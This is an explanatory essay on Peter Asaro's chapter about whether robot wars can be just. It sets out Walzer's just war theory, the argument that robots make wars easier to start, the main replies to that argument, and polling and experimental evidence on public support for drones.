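# Peter Asaro's "How Just Could a Robot War Be?" and just war theory

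## The chapter and the theory of just war it relies on

In the 2008 book chapter "How Just Could a Robot War Be?", the philosopher Peter Asaro, then at Rutgers University, asks whether wars fought with robots can meet the standards of just war theory. The theory concerns when a state may morally start a war and how it may fight one. Asaro uses the version that the political philosopher Michael Walzer set out in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The chapter is best known for Asaro's argument that when machines spare a country's own soldiers, its leaders can more easily start wars, including unjust ones.

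The chapter is on pages 50 to 64 of *Current Issues in Computing and Philosophy* (2008), which Philip Brey, Adam Briggle and Katinka Waelbers edited for IOS Press. The volume came out of a European conference on computing and philosophy held at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, in June 2007. The editors chose eighteen papers from more than eighty. Asaro's is one of four on robots and artificial agents, and it follows a roboticist's reflections on where research in the field was heading. Asaro came to the subject through history. In an interview, *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010), he recalls that he was writing a dissertation on cybernetic models of the brain when he was asked to review a book by Hans Moravec about robots with human-level cognition.

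In the abstract, Asaro observes that states may never stop fighting one another but do recognise moral limits on how they fight. He expects autonomous robotic soldiers to bring pressure to revise those limits. He examines where robots fit into Walzer's framework, where they strain it, and how international law might regulate them. He concludes that "deep contradictions arise" in the principles meant to govern war and in our intuitions about fighting it with autonomous machines. The abstract identifies a problem more than it judges whether using robot soldiers is acceptable. According to the magazine H+, in an account reproduced on the Lifeboat Foundation's page on Asaro, their use is neither "completely morally acceptable nor completely morally unacceptable" by Walzer's theory. H+ interviewed Asaro about the chapter in 2009, and Engadget relayed the interview in *Philosopher ponders the implications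 of robot warfare* (2009). Asaro called for a treaty ban later.

When Asaro's chapter appeared, philosophers had only begun to write about military robots. A year earlier, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, had asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would count as a war crime if a human did it. Sparrow argued that neither the programmer, nor the commanding officer, nor the machine could fairly be blamed, so using such weapons would be unethical. The paper lists the effect of robots on "the threshold of conflict" among the questions it sets aside, because if nobody can answer for what these weapons do, the other questions need not arise. Asaro took up the question about the threshold. Others were plainly thinking about it too. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008) opens by inviting the reader to imagine a war from which soldiers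 no longer come home in flag-draped caskets.

### War judged twice

Just war theorists think that some wars are justified, but that even those should be limited. Their position lies between pacifism, the view that no war is justified, and the view of some realists that morality stops applying once fighting starts. Walzer's book has greatly influenced philosophers, lawyers and soldiers, and for many years it was a standard text at the US military academy at West Point.

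Walzer begins from the claim that people judge every war twice, asking whether a state had good reason to fight and whether it fought by acceptable means. The older Latin names for these judgements are *jus ad bellum*, the conditions for justly starting a war, and *jus in bello*, the rules for fighting one justly.

Walzer organises his account of *jus ad bellum* around aggression and resistance to it, while the wider tradition uses a checklist. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) lists four conditions. The war must have a just cause. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 had one, because it was resisting an actual invasion. Walzer denies that the coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 had one, because its aim was to replace a government, and he does not think that a regime's capacity for aggression or massacre justifies war when it is committing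 neither. A legitimate authority, such as a government, must also declare the war, so a general who attacks a neighbouring country on private initiative fails this condition.

Proportionality of the war requires that the harm a war does to everyone, enemies included, not exceed the good it achieves. A war that killed a hundred thousand people to recover an uninhabited island would fail this test, however sound the claim to the island. Leaders have to weigh the harm and the good before anyone knows how the war will go, which is one reason Walzer thinks the condition does rather little to restrain states in practice.

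Under the condition of last resort, a state may choose war only when no alternative has a good chance of meeting the threat. The government must judge honestly whether another course would probably work, but it need not try every alternative, because someone can always think of one more and no war would ever meet the condition. Walzer's example is again Iraq, where an embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones had contained Saddam Hussein's government since 1991 and, in his view, had made the war of 2003 unnecessary.

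Lists of the conditions for a just war differ a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *War*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, adds right intention, which a state lacks if it uses a massacre next door as a pretext for seizing oilfields, and a reasonable prospect of success, which a tiny state lacks if it attacks a great power with no hope of winning anything. Lazar also argues that only proportionality and last resort are strictly necessary, because a war that fails the other conditions might still be the least awful option open to a state, and would then be permissible. This matters for Asaro's chapter because those are the two conditions that a weapon might affect.

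The rules of *jus in bello* apply to single attacks and operations. Discrimination allows soldiers to intentionally attack only combatants, not civilians, so a pilot may bomb an ammunition depot but not a market to frighten a city. A separate rule of proportionality weighs the civilian harm an attacker foresees but does not intend against the military advantage of that attack. Destroying one parked truck cannot justify bringing down the apartment block beside it. Necessity requires the least harmful means that will achieve the objective, so a commander who can blow up a bridge at night, when nobody is on it, may not do so at rush hour. Soldiers who are out of the fight are also protected, and Walzer counts it wrong to kill the wounded or those trying to surrender.

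### Why Walzer keeps the judgements apart

Walzer calls judgements about whether a war is just and whether it is fought justly "logically independent". A state with a just cause can fight unjustly, for example by bombing cities, and an aggressor's army can follow every rule of war. His example of the second is Erwin Rommel, the German general, who fought for Hitler but burned Hitler's order to kill enemy soldiers found behind the German line. Nearly everyone who writes about Rommel praises him for this, and Walzer asks what has to be true for that praise to make sense.

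Walzer holds soldiers responsible for how they fight, but not for the war itself, which is their leaders' responsibility. If Rommel shared the guilt for Germany's aggression, every enemy soldier his men killed was a murder victim, and in sparing prisoners he was like a burglar who kills some members of a household but spares the grandfather. The chief British prosecutor at Nuremberg argued this way, saying that nothing justifies killing in an illegal war. Walzer replies that we do not in fact see Rommel like that, and he attributes this to political obedience. Rulers choose wars, and soldiers serve in them out of loyalty or fear, often very young and usually with no reliable way of finding out whether the cause is good.

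This leads Walzer to the moral equality of soldiers, the view that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other, whichever side's cause is just. He sees enemy soldiers as no less blameless or trapped than one's own. Walzer thinks the rules of war could not survive without this equality, because a war in which only one side had the right to kill would be a police action against criminals, who have no right to shoot back. He applies it even to the Korean War, where one army fought under the authority of the United Nations.

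Robert Nozick had already objected to this argument. He held that a soldier has a duty to find out whether his side's cause is just, and that absolving soldiers of this duty hardly encourages them to think. Walzer agrees that "some bucks stop with each of us" but answers that we cannot blame soldiers merely to encourage others to think. Soldiers must first be blameworthy, and they usually are not, because of the pressure that states put on them.

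Jeff McMahan and the revisionist school he leads reject the separation. On their view, the only right thing soldiers fighting for a wrongful aim can do is lay down their weapons, however careful they are to spare civilians. Lazar thinks the revisionists have radically undermined Walzer's defence of his principles, though he believes other arguments can support broadly similar conclusions. Frowe (2021), in *The ethics of war*, still counts the relation between the two sets of rules among the field's key debates.

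### Where weapons fit

Weapons have a modest place in Walzer's scheme. He divides the rules of combat into those about whom soldiers may kill and those about when and how, and rules about weapons mostly belong to the second group. He takes an example from anthropology of a people whose warriors fight with unfeathered arrows, which fly so badly that men can dodge them and few die. Walzer thinks this an excellent rule and would condemn the warrior who first broke it. But if the tribes agreed to use feathers, they would violate no basic moral principle, since the men killed by the better arrows were open to attack anyway. On this reasoning, a robot that merely kills enemy soldiers more efficiently raises no deep question. The inability to tell a soldier from a farmer would be a very serious problem, but it is one of discrimination and so also belongs to *jus in bello*.

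Asaro's approach is unusual because he asks how robots would affect the decision to go to war. As Blanchard and Taddeo observe, theorists place weapons "almost exclusively" under *jus in bello*, so one would expect robots to matter little to *jus ad bellum*. Whether a lawful government declared a war has nothing to do with what its army carries, and a just cause depends on what happened before the war. An invasion, for instance, is the same wrong whether the victim fights back with rifles or with machines. Many of the later works that PhilArchive lists as citing the chapter keep to *jus in bello*. Marcus Schulzke, for example, examined military robots in 2011 in terms of discrimination and proportionality in combat, and argued that they could show as much restraint as human soldiers.

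Asaro's question need not break with Walzer. Walzer separates two judgements, which leaves open whether the means of fighting affect how often states fight, and he thinks they can. The mercenaries of Renaissance Italy were expensive, so their commanders manoeuvred a great deal and fought few bloody battles. Conscription made soldiers cheap, and Napoleon is said to have boasted that he could sustain losses of 30,000 men a month. Walzer doubts that Napoleon could have done so if he had needed to ask the men first, and he says that a need for soldiers' consent "would surely limit the occasions of war". Walzer was not writing about robots, which do not have to consent to fight, but the passage shows that someone who accepts his framework can worry about how an army's make-up affects its leaders' readiness to fight.

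### Which machines are in question

The term "robot" covers machines with different degrees of autonomy. A person controls a remotely operated weapon from a distance and decides when it fires. A semi-autonomous weapon does part of the work alone, such as steering itself to a target a person has picked. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some definitions are stricter; Blanchard and Taddeo, for example, require that the system can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, though people may still supervise it while it works.

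When Asaro wrote, the familiar robotic weapons were remotely operated. American forces had fired missiles from Predator drones in Afghanistan and were using the aircraft routinely in Iraq. The US Army had also announced that it would send an armed version of a bomb-disposal robot to Iraq, with a soldier at the controls. The 2003 invasion force had brought no ground robots. Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* puts the number in Iraq at about 12,000 by the end of 2008, including many unarmed ones.

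Guided munitions already did more by themselves. Sparrow describes a Boeing cruise missile, the SLAM-ER, that could choose a target once it reached its area of operations, and a Northrop Grumman munition that found tanks by their sound. The US Air Force was developing another, LOCAAS, to search about 33 square miles with laser radar and choose one of three warhead settings for whatever it found. The definition of an autonomous weapon, read literally, includes all of these. Sparrow classes many existing systems as "fire and forget" weapons, which he thinks raise no ethical problems beyond those of other long-range weapons. He limits his argument to future machines that would learn from experience and act on reasons of their own.

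Lethal autonomous weapons did not exist when Asaro wrote his chapter. Most military robots then needed some human supervision, and the manager of the US Army's main robotics project assured Sparrow that a person would approve every decision to open fire. Sparrow doubted that this would last, because combat was becoming too fast for human reactions and an enemy could jam the radio link. But eight years after Asaro's chapter, Horowitz (2016) still wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that such weapons did not generally exist.

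Asaro's abstract covers autonomous and semi-autonomous robots as well as "smart" bombs, and treats robotic soldiers as imminent. His worry about the decision to go to war extends beyond robotic soldiers. In a passage that Blanchard and Taddeo quote, he writes of technologies that promise to lower the risks to a country's own forces, and a drone piloted from another country does this as well as a machine that picks its own targets. Sparrow also gives avoiding politically unacceptable casualties as one of the two main reasons for military interest in uninhabited combat aircraft. The other is that they should cost less than piloted aircraft.

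## The argument that robots make unjust wars easier to start

In a passage that Blanchard and Taddeo quote, Asaro writes that once a state's leaders have decided on a war, they mount a propaganda effort whether or not their motives are just. This effort matters most in a democracy whose citizens disagree about the war, because defying them hurts a leader politically. Asaro thinks a central part of the propaganda is an estimate of how many of the country's own people will die, even when those people are volunteer soldiers. Leaders have responded by keeping to relatively safe kinds of fighting and investing in technology that lowers the risk to their forces. He concludes that this underlies one of the strongest moral objections to robotic soldiers, which is that they could make it easier for leaders to take "an unwilling nation into war".

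This is the threshold argument, and it has four steps:

1. Leaders, above all in democracies, must win public support for a war.
2. The number of their own soldiers whom people expect to die weighs heavily in that support.
3. Robots lower that number.
4. So leaders who have robots can start wars that the public would otherwise refuse, including unjust ones.

Asaro's word "unwilling" covers two different situations. A leader might promise a war without casualties and be lying, or at least be far too hopeful. But the promise might also be true, and a public that objected only to losing its own soldiers might then drop its objection. The nation would no longer be unwilling, but it would have agreed to the war for a reason unrelated to whether the war is just. This second situation would be harder to guard against, since newspapers would have no lie to expose.

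### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not Asaro's. Suppose that a leader can politically afford a war if

G > K + cD

where G is the political gain the leader expects from the war, D is the number of the country's own soldiers likely to die, c is the political cost of each death, and K is every other political cost, such as money and diplomatic trouble. Let K be 20 and c be 0.05. If the leader expects 2,000 deaths, the gain must exceed 20 + 0.05 × 2,000, which is 120. If robots cut the expected deaths to 200, the gain need only exceed 20 + 10, which is 30. Wars with a gain between 30 and 120 are now affordable, and before they were not.

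| Imaginary war | Political gain | Affordable with soldiers (bar of 120) | Affordable with robots (bar of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repelling an invasion | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| Seizing a neighbour's oilfields | 70 | No | Yes |
| Stopping a massacre abroad | 60 | No | Yes |
| Avenging an insult | 15 | No | No |

The robots have made two wars possible. One is clearly aggression and the other may well be just, but the leader weighs both in the same way.

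The sum leaves out foreign deaths, although proportionality of the war requires leaders to count them. If the war for the oilfields would kill 20,000 foreigners, robots would reduce total deaths from 22,000 to 20,200, or by about 8%, while the political bar would fall by 75%. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Blanchard and Taddeo also quote, makes the same point when he argues that the body bags that come home are the ones that restrain leaders. In his 2010 interview, Asaro worried that new military technology shifts risk from soldiers to civilians. If fighting by robot killed more than 1,800 additional foreigners, the war would be deadlier than before and still seem politically easy to the leader who started it.

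The result depends a good deal on c. A dictator who hardly suffers when soldiers die might have a c of 0.001, in which case the same robots lower the threshold only from 22 to 20.2. So robots matter most in countries where the public can punish a leader for casualties.

In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci doubts that soldiers' deaths are the whole explanation, or even the main one. He points to a May 2013 speech in which President Obama defended drone strikes by arguing that sending troops would make Americans look like an occupying army and might set off an international crisis. Drone operations are also harder for journalists to report on and are exempt from some of the procedures that govern other operations. In the example, all of these differences lower K, which would make war easier to start even for a leader who expected no casualties either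 way.

Di Nucci also questions whether robots spare a country's own people, because enemies who cannot reach its soldiers may attack its civilians instead. He offers no evidence that they do. But if a leader foresaw 1,800 such deaths and expected the public to mind them as much as soldiers' deaths, the bar would be back at 120.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who object that robots make wars easier to start might mean that there will be more wars, that there will be more unjust wars, that a larger share of wars will be unjust, or that using robots in war is itself wrong. Asaro's premises support some of these claims better than others.

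The conclusion that robots will lead to more wars also assumes that leaders want some of the wars that robots make easier to start. Di Nucci points out that making something easier does not always make it more likely. One must also assume that nothing offsets the effect. Lin and colleagues suggest that a country might build a force so overwhelming that nobody would risk fighting it, though they admit that this could instead spark an arms race. Finally, much of the violence that drones have made possible, such as the killing of individual suspects, is not war in the traditional sense, so governments could kill more people abroad without the number of wars rising.

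If robots lead to more wars, they probably lead to more unjust ones too. This follows as long as some of the additional wars are unjust and robots don't prevent at least as many unjust wars elsewhere, for example by protecting weak states from attack. However, robots can also make a disproportionate war proportionate by reducing soldiers' deaths, which count in proportionality like anyone else's. An intervention that would save 1,500 people is hard to defend if 2,000 soldiers would die, but it may be worthwhile if robots reduce that number to 200.

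It is much harder to show that a larger share of wars will be unjust. Imagine that states would have fought ten wars, six of them unjust, and that robots add five more. If two of the five are unjust, the number of unjust wars rises from six to eight, but their share falls from 60% to 53%. If four are unjust, the share rises to 67%. The result depends on which wars the fear of casualties had been preventing. Most were probably wars of choice, because a country under invasion will usually fight whatever the losses. That might make them unjust more often than average, but wars of choice include those fought to rescue people. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, whom Di Nucci discusses, argue that drones could enable just wars as easily as unjust ones, and that fear of casualties has kept governments from intervening where they should have. Di Nucci accepts that a lower threshold for war is not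 always bad. He thinks the interesting question is whether it is bad overall, and that remains open.

This argument's premises do not support the claim that using robots is itself wrong. A country that repels an invasion with robots would have fought anyway, and on this argument it does nothing wrong by keeping its soldiers out of danger. Asaro's mixed verdict in 2008 is consistent with this. Anyone who thinks using robots is wrong in every war needs a different argument. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow looks for one in the foundations of *jus in bello*.

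### Armour, medicine and other ways of saving soldiers

In a report for the US Navy that answers Asaro by name, Lin and colleagues say they think the argument condemns far too much. If it is wrong to make war more palatable, they say, then armies should not try to reduce their casualties, improve battlefield medicine or do any research that would bring victory sooner. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that soldiers should fight with primitive weapons and no armour, so that nobody would start a war except in extreme circumstances. They call this counterintuitive at best and dangerously foolish at worst, particularly if other countries kept their robots. They concede that there is some sense in the idea that war must be terrible enough to deter people from starting it.

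The philosopher Bradley Strawser had a similar reply for drones, and Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, extends it to autonomous weapons. Gunpowder, steam-powered steel ships and nuclear weapons each gave some states a sudden advantage that could have tempted them into unjust wars, so a consistent objector should oppose all new military technology. Dombrovszki makes an exception for medical technology, but it is not clear why. If better field surgery cut the expected deaths in the example from 2,000 to 1,500, the bar would fall from 120 to 95 for the same reason it falls with robots, so Lin and colleagues are right to put medicine on the list.

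Strawser also believes that a state fighting a just war has a duty to give its soldiers whatever weapon best protects them while still accomplishing the mission. He calls this the principle of unnecessary risk, according to the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). Strawser grants that drones might make unjust wars more likely, but he does not think such a prediction can justify deliberately exposing soldiers to needless danger.

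This argument is persuasive when applied to a commander fighting a just war, but less so when applied to a parliament deciding whether to buy a robot army. The principle applies only if the war is just, and the parliament cannot know which wars a later government will choose.

David Cortright, a critic of drone warfare, complained in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012) that his opponents had misread him on this point. He worried that the availability of drones might weaken moral and political constraints on using force, but he did not object to keeping troops safer. The two views are compatible.

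Robots also differ from armour in degree. A government that issues better armour must still find people to send and explain to their families why some of them died. With enough robots, D might approach zero, and then only K would deter a leader from starting a war.

But the difference is only one of degree. Lin and colleagues refute the claim that lowering the threshold for war is enough to condemn a technology, though not the weaker claim that it counts against one. Defenders of the threshold argument who make only the weaker claim can say that armour makes war slightly easier to start but is well worth having because it saves a great many lives. They must then weigh the harms and benefits of robots in the same way, and cannot know beforehand that the harms will be greater.

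### Who is to blame, and what can be calculated

Blanchard and Taddeo doubt that the worry belongs under *jus ad bellum*. A leader who goes to war while a promising alternative remains violates last resort, with or without robots. The fault is the leader's unwillingness to respect the condition, and whether leaders are willing is an empirical question that doesn't change the condition itself. Lin and colleagues had similarly argued that robots make no difference to whether a war is defensive, proportionate or a last resort. They are wrong about proportionality, since robots change how many people die. But having robots does not make it permissible for a leader to start a war of aggression that would otherwise be forbidden.

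This settles who is to blame for an unjust war, but not which weapons a country should buy. Similarly, a drunk driver who kills someone is responsible for the death, but a town may still have good reason to refuse a licence to a bar on the motorway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a division among theorists. Some take an "interactional" approach and ask what moral reasons individuals and groups have when they act. Others ask about institutions, and many of them would judge a set of rules by whether it has better long-run results than any feasible alternative. Blanchard and Taddeo's reply is strong on the interactional approach, because a leader's duties stay the same. But it doesn't address the institutional concern that rules leaders obeyed when wars were hard to start may work badly when wars are easy to start.

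At least by 2010, Asaro seems to have come to see the problem as institutional. In the interview, he called the critical ethical issues "systemic" and said that more ethical soldiers or robots would not by themselves make wars more ethical. He also complained that frameworks for ethical decisions ignore how technology changes the options people have. Blanchard and Taddeo partly agree with him. They accept that weapons can influence how leaders judge whether war is a last resort, and that beliefs about precise, painless force can help wars spread and escalate.

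Blanchard and Taddeo's other main objection concerns proportionality. Predicting the harm of one war is hard enough, but to show that autonomous weapons do more harm than good, one would have to add up the effects of a series of future wars, each of which affects how long and how severe the next will be. They borrow a point from Walzer, who was answering the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's claim that the kindest war is a quick one. A side that abandons restraint may win sooner, but if its enemy does the same, the war may be shorter or longer, and there is no general rule. Blanchard and Taddeo add that autonomous weapons may change what war is, making wars before and after them too different to compare.

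The objection works against an overall verdict on the weapon, because robots could bring more wars but fewer deaths, and nobody knows whether they will. Ten wars that each kill 20,000 people kill 200,000, for example, while fifteen that each kill 12,000 kill 180,000. But it is still possible to predict that leaders will start more wars when they have less to lose, even without knowing the total number of deaths. A tax official can likewise expect cheaper cigarettes to sell better without knowing how many packets people will smoke.

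The argument holds as a claim about incentives, though a smaller one than its defenders often want. Where a public minds its own soldiers' deaths much more than foreigners', the prospect of losing soldiers restrains its leaders, and robots weaken that restraint. The restraint was always crude, since it could stop a rescue as readily as a conquest. A country that buys robots might replace it with a more selective one, such as requiring the legislature to vote on any attack abroad after seeing an estimate of foreign deaths. Without a replacement, robots give its leaders more freedom to start wars without giving them any more reason to choose just ones.

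### Roff's case against even a defensive war

Roff (2015) argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* that a state planning to fight with autonomous weapons may not go to war, even against a clearly unjust aggressor. This conclusion is much stronger than Asaro's and does not depend on his premises about public opinion.

In Roff's example, one state threatens another's territory or independence, and the defender would send only machines. Roff has two doubts about the defender's right to fight, which seems obvious because its own people stay safe and the harm falls on the aggressor. The first is about self-defence. If no human stands in the invader's path, the immediate danger is to machines, and the law does not generally permit killing to protect property. Roff grants, for the sake of argument, that the threat to the state is enough to justify force. But then,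 she says, the defender must consider what happens if the machines fail and human soldiers have to take over.

Her second and more important doubt is that the defender has stopped calculating too early. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, she holds that a state may count only those benefits that are connected to its just cause but must count every harm it foresees. It must also count them at each later stage of the conflict. If b is the benefit and h the harm at each time T<sub>i</sub>, the war is proportionate only if

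P = Σ [b(T<sub>i</sub>) − h(T<sub>i</sub>)] ≥ 0

where the values at each stage depend on what happened earlier. To take invented numbers, a first round with a benefit of 50 and a harm of 10 looks excellent. If it leads to a second round with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 60, the total is −10 and the state should not have fought.

Roff expects later rounds to go badly for two reasons. First, she thinks people attacked by machines will conclude that their enemy does not consider their lives worth the risk of sending a soldier, and will hate that enemy more. She cites evidence that American drone strikes helped terrorist groups to recruit. Hatred makes wars harder to settle. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended in a negotiated settlement, whereas about two-thirds of civil wars, where distrust runs higher, ended in surrender or destruction. Roff thinks robots would make wars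 between states end more like civil wars. Second, she argues that one state's use of autonomous weapons would probably start an arms race, which would make such wars easier to wage and more frequent.

She accepts the uncomfortable result that a state may have to endanger some of its people to defend the rest. She answers the objection that this is morally perverse by arguing that a war without casualties is an illusion that comes from looking at only one round.

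Roff is right that a defender should look further ahead than the first battle. But her conclusion requires the harms of a bitter peace and an arms race to outweigh a country's independence. She estimates neither harm and calls her own arguments conjectural. The evidence about drones comes from campaigns against suspected militants in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, where people may resent a foreign power's strikes for reasons that would not apply if robots stopped an invading army at a border. Human soldiers also cause hatred, so one would need to know how much robots add. Blanchard and Taddeo's doubts about adding up future harms therefore damage Roff's argument more than Asaro's, because hers depends on the total.

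## Evidence on whether sparing soldiers leads to more war

The threshold argument depends on factual claims about how the public and its leaders behave. Researchers can study public support with experiments, but leaders' decisions are harder to study because nobody can repeat the same crisis with and without robots. Most of the evidence concerns remotely operated drones, and only some of it applies to autonomous weapons.

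### How much the public minds

*The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke 2015), a monograph for the US Army War College, reviews earlier research on how the public reacts to military deaths. Many studies find that heavy losses turn people in democracies against a war. But Christopher Gelpi and colleagues found that people care most about whether the war will succeed. Charles Hyde, writing for the US Naval War College, called the public's aversion to casualties a myth, but found strong evidence that policymakers and senior officers believe in it. Their belief may be enough to support the threshold argument, because a leader who wrongly expects voters to punish him for casualties will still hesitate to risk soldiers' lives.

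Sauer and Schörnig (2012) report in *Killer drones* that democratic publics accept heavy losses when their country is fighting for survival, but far fewer in wars of choice such as humanitarian missions. This fits the earlier guess about which wars the fear of casualties prevents.

Opinion polls offer mixed evidence. In September 2014, during the debate over how to respond to the Islamic State, far more Americans favoured air strikes than ground troops. Yet sending military advisers to Iraq, where they might come under fire, was almost as popular as air strikes. In another poll that summer, more people chose drones and cruise missiles than piloted aircraft, but the largest group wanted both, perhaps because they thought the combination would work better. The think tank CNAS (2016) also pointed out that polls about drone strikes may only measure what Americans think of air strikes from any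 aircraft.

To isolate the effect of the weapon, Walsh and Schulzke ran an experiment in January 2015 with 3,784 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of twelve invented news stories about an American plan to use force in Yemen. The stories combined three kinds of attack (by drone, by piloted aircraft or by ground troops) with four goals: attacking terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings, and protecting a government from violent overthrow. The drone stories said that no American would be at risk. The piloted-aircraft stories said that the enemy probably had no weapons that could reach the aircraft, and the ground-troop stories left readers to judge the danger. Participants then estimated American casualties and rated their approval of the attack.

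Participants expected the fewest casualties from drones and the most from ground troops, and they approved of drone attacks more than ground attacks for all four goals. But the difference was small, roughly the same size as the difference in approval between men and women, and average approval stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove." Whatever the weapon, participants were most willing to attack terrorists.

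An effect of this size could be decisive when opinion is evenly divided. In a hypothetical case where 47% of voters would support an attack by ground troops, and using drones raised support by six points, the leader would gain a majority. If support started at 30%, the same increase would change little. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones lower inhibitions against war but are unlikely to have a strong effect on how often wars happen.

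The experiment doesn't really support the second half of that conclusion. When participants estimated casualties, the highest answer they could choose was 11 to 100, so the experiment compared no deaths with at most a hundred. A leader considering an invasion might expect thousands of deaths, and a weapon that prevented them could change public opinion much more. Participants also answered before any fighting had begun, but support for a real war often falls as losses mount, and a leader who remembers Vietnam will take that into account.

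McDonald and Walsh (2020), who repeated and extended the study in three further experiments, argue that the effect may be overstated because leaders do not choose weapons at random. Leaders may prefer drones in conflicts where ground troops would face especially great danger, so a realistic comparison has to account for the conflict as well as the weapon.

When the goal was to stop mass killings, participants preferred piloted aircraft to drones, a result Walsh and Schulzke could not explain. This counts against the hope that drones will make it easier to win support for rescuing people. Participants still preferred drones to ground troops, however, so drones might help a government win support if it would otherwise have to send an army.

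The earlier worked example assumed that foreign deaths do a leader no political harm. Walsh and Schulzke cite several studies in which the suffering of foreign civilians hardly affected public opinion. But in separate research, Walsh found that people's views of drone strikes depended strongly on how many civilians they expected to die, even more than on American military deaths. People also seemed to mind civilian deaths more when precision weapons caused them. If so, drones create a new political risk for leaders that partly replaces the risk of losing soldiers, but only if the public finds out how many civilians have died.

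### What autonomy adds

These experiments concern remotely piloted drones. Walsh and Schulzke doubt that autonomy would increase support by reducing casualties further, since a pilot far from the battlefield is already safe. They think an autonomous drone would have about the same effect on public opinion as the remotely piloted one it replaced.

That reasoning doesn't cover jobs that remotely operated weapons cannot do. Sauer and Schörnig cite an estimate that one Predator or Reaper drone needs as many as 170 people to launch, fly, recover and repair it and to handle its images. A machine that needed neither a pilot nor a radio link that an enemy can jam could replace soldiers where they still have to go today, and so lower expected casualties in a way that present drones do not.

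Autonomy might also change support for reasons unrelated to soldiers' safety. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied a weapon's degree of autonomy in three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. They measured support for using force, trust in the weapon, and how much people blamed its operator when a mistake killed civilians. A leader who expected to be blamed for a machine's mistakes might be more reluctant to use it, even with no soldiers at risk.

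The cross-national study *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) reports that surveys often find opposition to autonomous weapons, while experiments suggest that support depends on the circumstances. Nearly all of those experiments used American participants, and many described attacks on terrorists, which may have inflated approval. That suspicion is reasonable because terrorists were also the most popular target in the War College results.

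People can also support a weapon without wanting a war. *AI on the Battlefield?*, which draws on a survey of 2,500 Americans, links support for lethal autonomous weapons to a belief that other countries are competing with the United States. Someone with that belief might want the weapons only to deter an attack.

### From public opinion to leaders' decisions

Democracies have almost never fought one another. In 1795, Immanuel Kant suggested a reason: citizens who must fight a war and pay for it will be very cautious about starting one. Sauer and Schörnig point out that citizens who weigh the lives and money a war would take may agree to it once those losses are small enough. Democracies want to limit military spending, lose few soldiers and respect the laws of war, and unmanned weapons appear to help with all of these. The concerns that should keep democracies peaceful therefore also make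 them want weapons that could lead them to fight more.

As evidence that drones appeal to democracies, Sauer and Schörnig note that 24 of the 34 countries known to have medium or heavy drones in 2011 were democracies. We can infer little from this about whether those countries became more warlike. Wealth may also explain the pattern, since rich countries can most easily afford drones and tend to be democracies.

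Their example of the 2011 Libyan war is more telling. The Obama administration argued that it did not need authorisation from Congress under the War Powers Act because the American role was limited and involved no ground troops, and so no risk of American casualties. Safety for soldiers helped a president avoid a legal check on war as well as a political one. But the argument depended on there being no ground troops, so the administration could have made much the same case for a campaign with piloted aircraft.

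Leaders without drones have other ways to avoid casualties. Sauer and Schörnig mention hiring private military companies and bombing from the air while local allies fight on the ground. If a leader would otherwise have used one of these, drones did not make the war possible, and comparing drones with the country's own ground troops will exaggerate how much difference drones make.

A simple count of conflicts would be misleading. Countries that expect to fight have more reason to buy armed drones, so they might start more conflicts than other countries even if the drones had no effect. A better study would compare countries before and after they acquired drones with similar countries that never did. It would also need to count small attacks. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, whom Walsh and Schulzke discuss, suggest that drones could make major wars less likely and small ones more likely.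 If so, a list of major wars would show a decrease even though the total number of attacks had risen.

### Pakistan and Kosovo

In his 2010 interview, Asaro called American drone strikes in Pakistan a product of political expediency. The CIA began them in 2004, although the United States was not at war with Pakistan. The strikes support the threshold argument only if the United States would have attacked less without drones, and would have held back out of fear for its own soldiers.

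Without drones, there might well have been fewer attacks. David Dunn, a critic whom Walsh and Schulzke quote, argued that drones had made killing suspected terrorists politically and technically easier than arresting them. But if the alternative was a large cross-border ground operation, drones may have reduced the violence. Walsh and Schulzke also suspect that critics blame drones for some effects of the wider campaign against terrorism.

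It is less clear that fear for soldiers would have been the reason. In a 2013 speech, Obama gave a diplomatic reason, and Di Nucci cites some evidence that the Pakistani authorities could accept drones more easily than other operations. He admits that a president's public reasons may not be the real ones. Still, if Obama meant what he said, the strikes show that drones can make force easier to use, but not that Asaro's explanation is right.

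In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks, mostly from piloted aircraft, and lost nobody in combat. President Clinton said at the start that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight. The case supports the premise about casualties if NATO would have stayed out of a war it could fight only on the ground. Earlier US decisions suggest that it might have. The United States left Somalia after a deadly battle in Mogadishu in 1993, and Di Nucci reports that Beauchamp and Savulescu think aversion to casualties also helped keep it out of Rwanda. But NATO's members had more at stake in Europe than in Africa, so they might have fought over Kosovo even at greater risk to their soldiers.

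Kosovo is weaker evidence about robots. If piloted aircraft could already fight a war without losses, drones could hardly have made that war safer for NATO, so they would hardly have lowered the threshold for war much further. But they might have changed how NATO fought. Sauer and Schörnig note that NATO's aircraft had to stay above a minimum height to avoid Serbian anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less accurate. Drones could have flown lower. Beauchamp and Savulescu see this kind of caution as a reason to welcome drones, because it leaves the people an intervention is meant to protect in greater danger.

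### Whether the violence moves elsewhere

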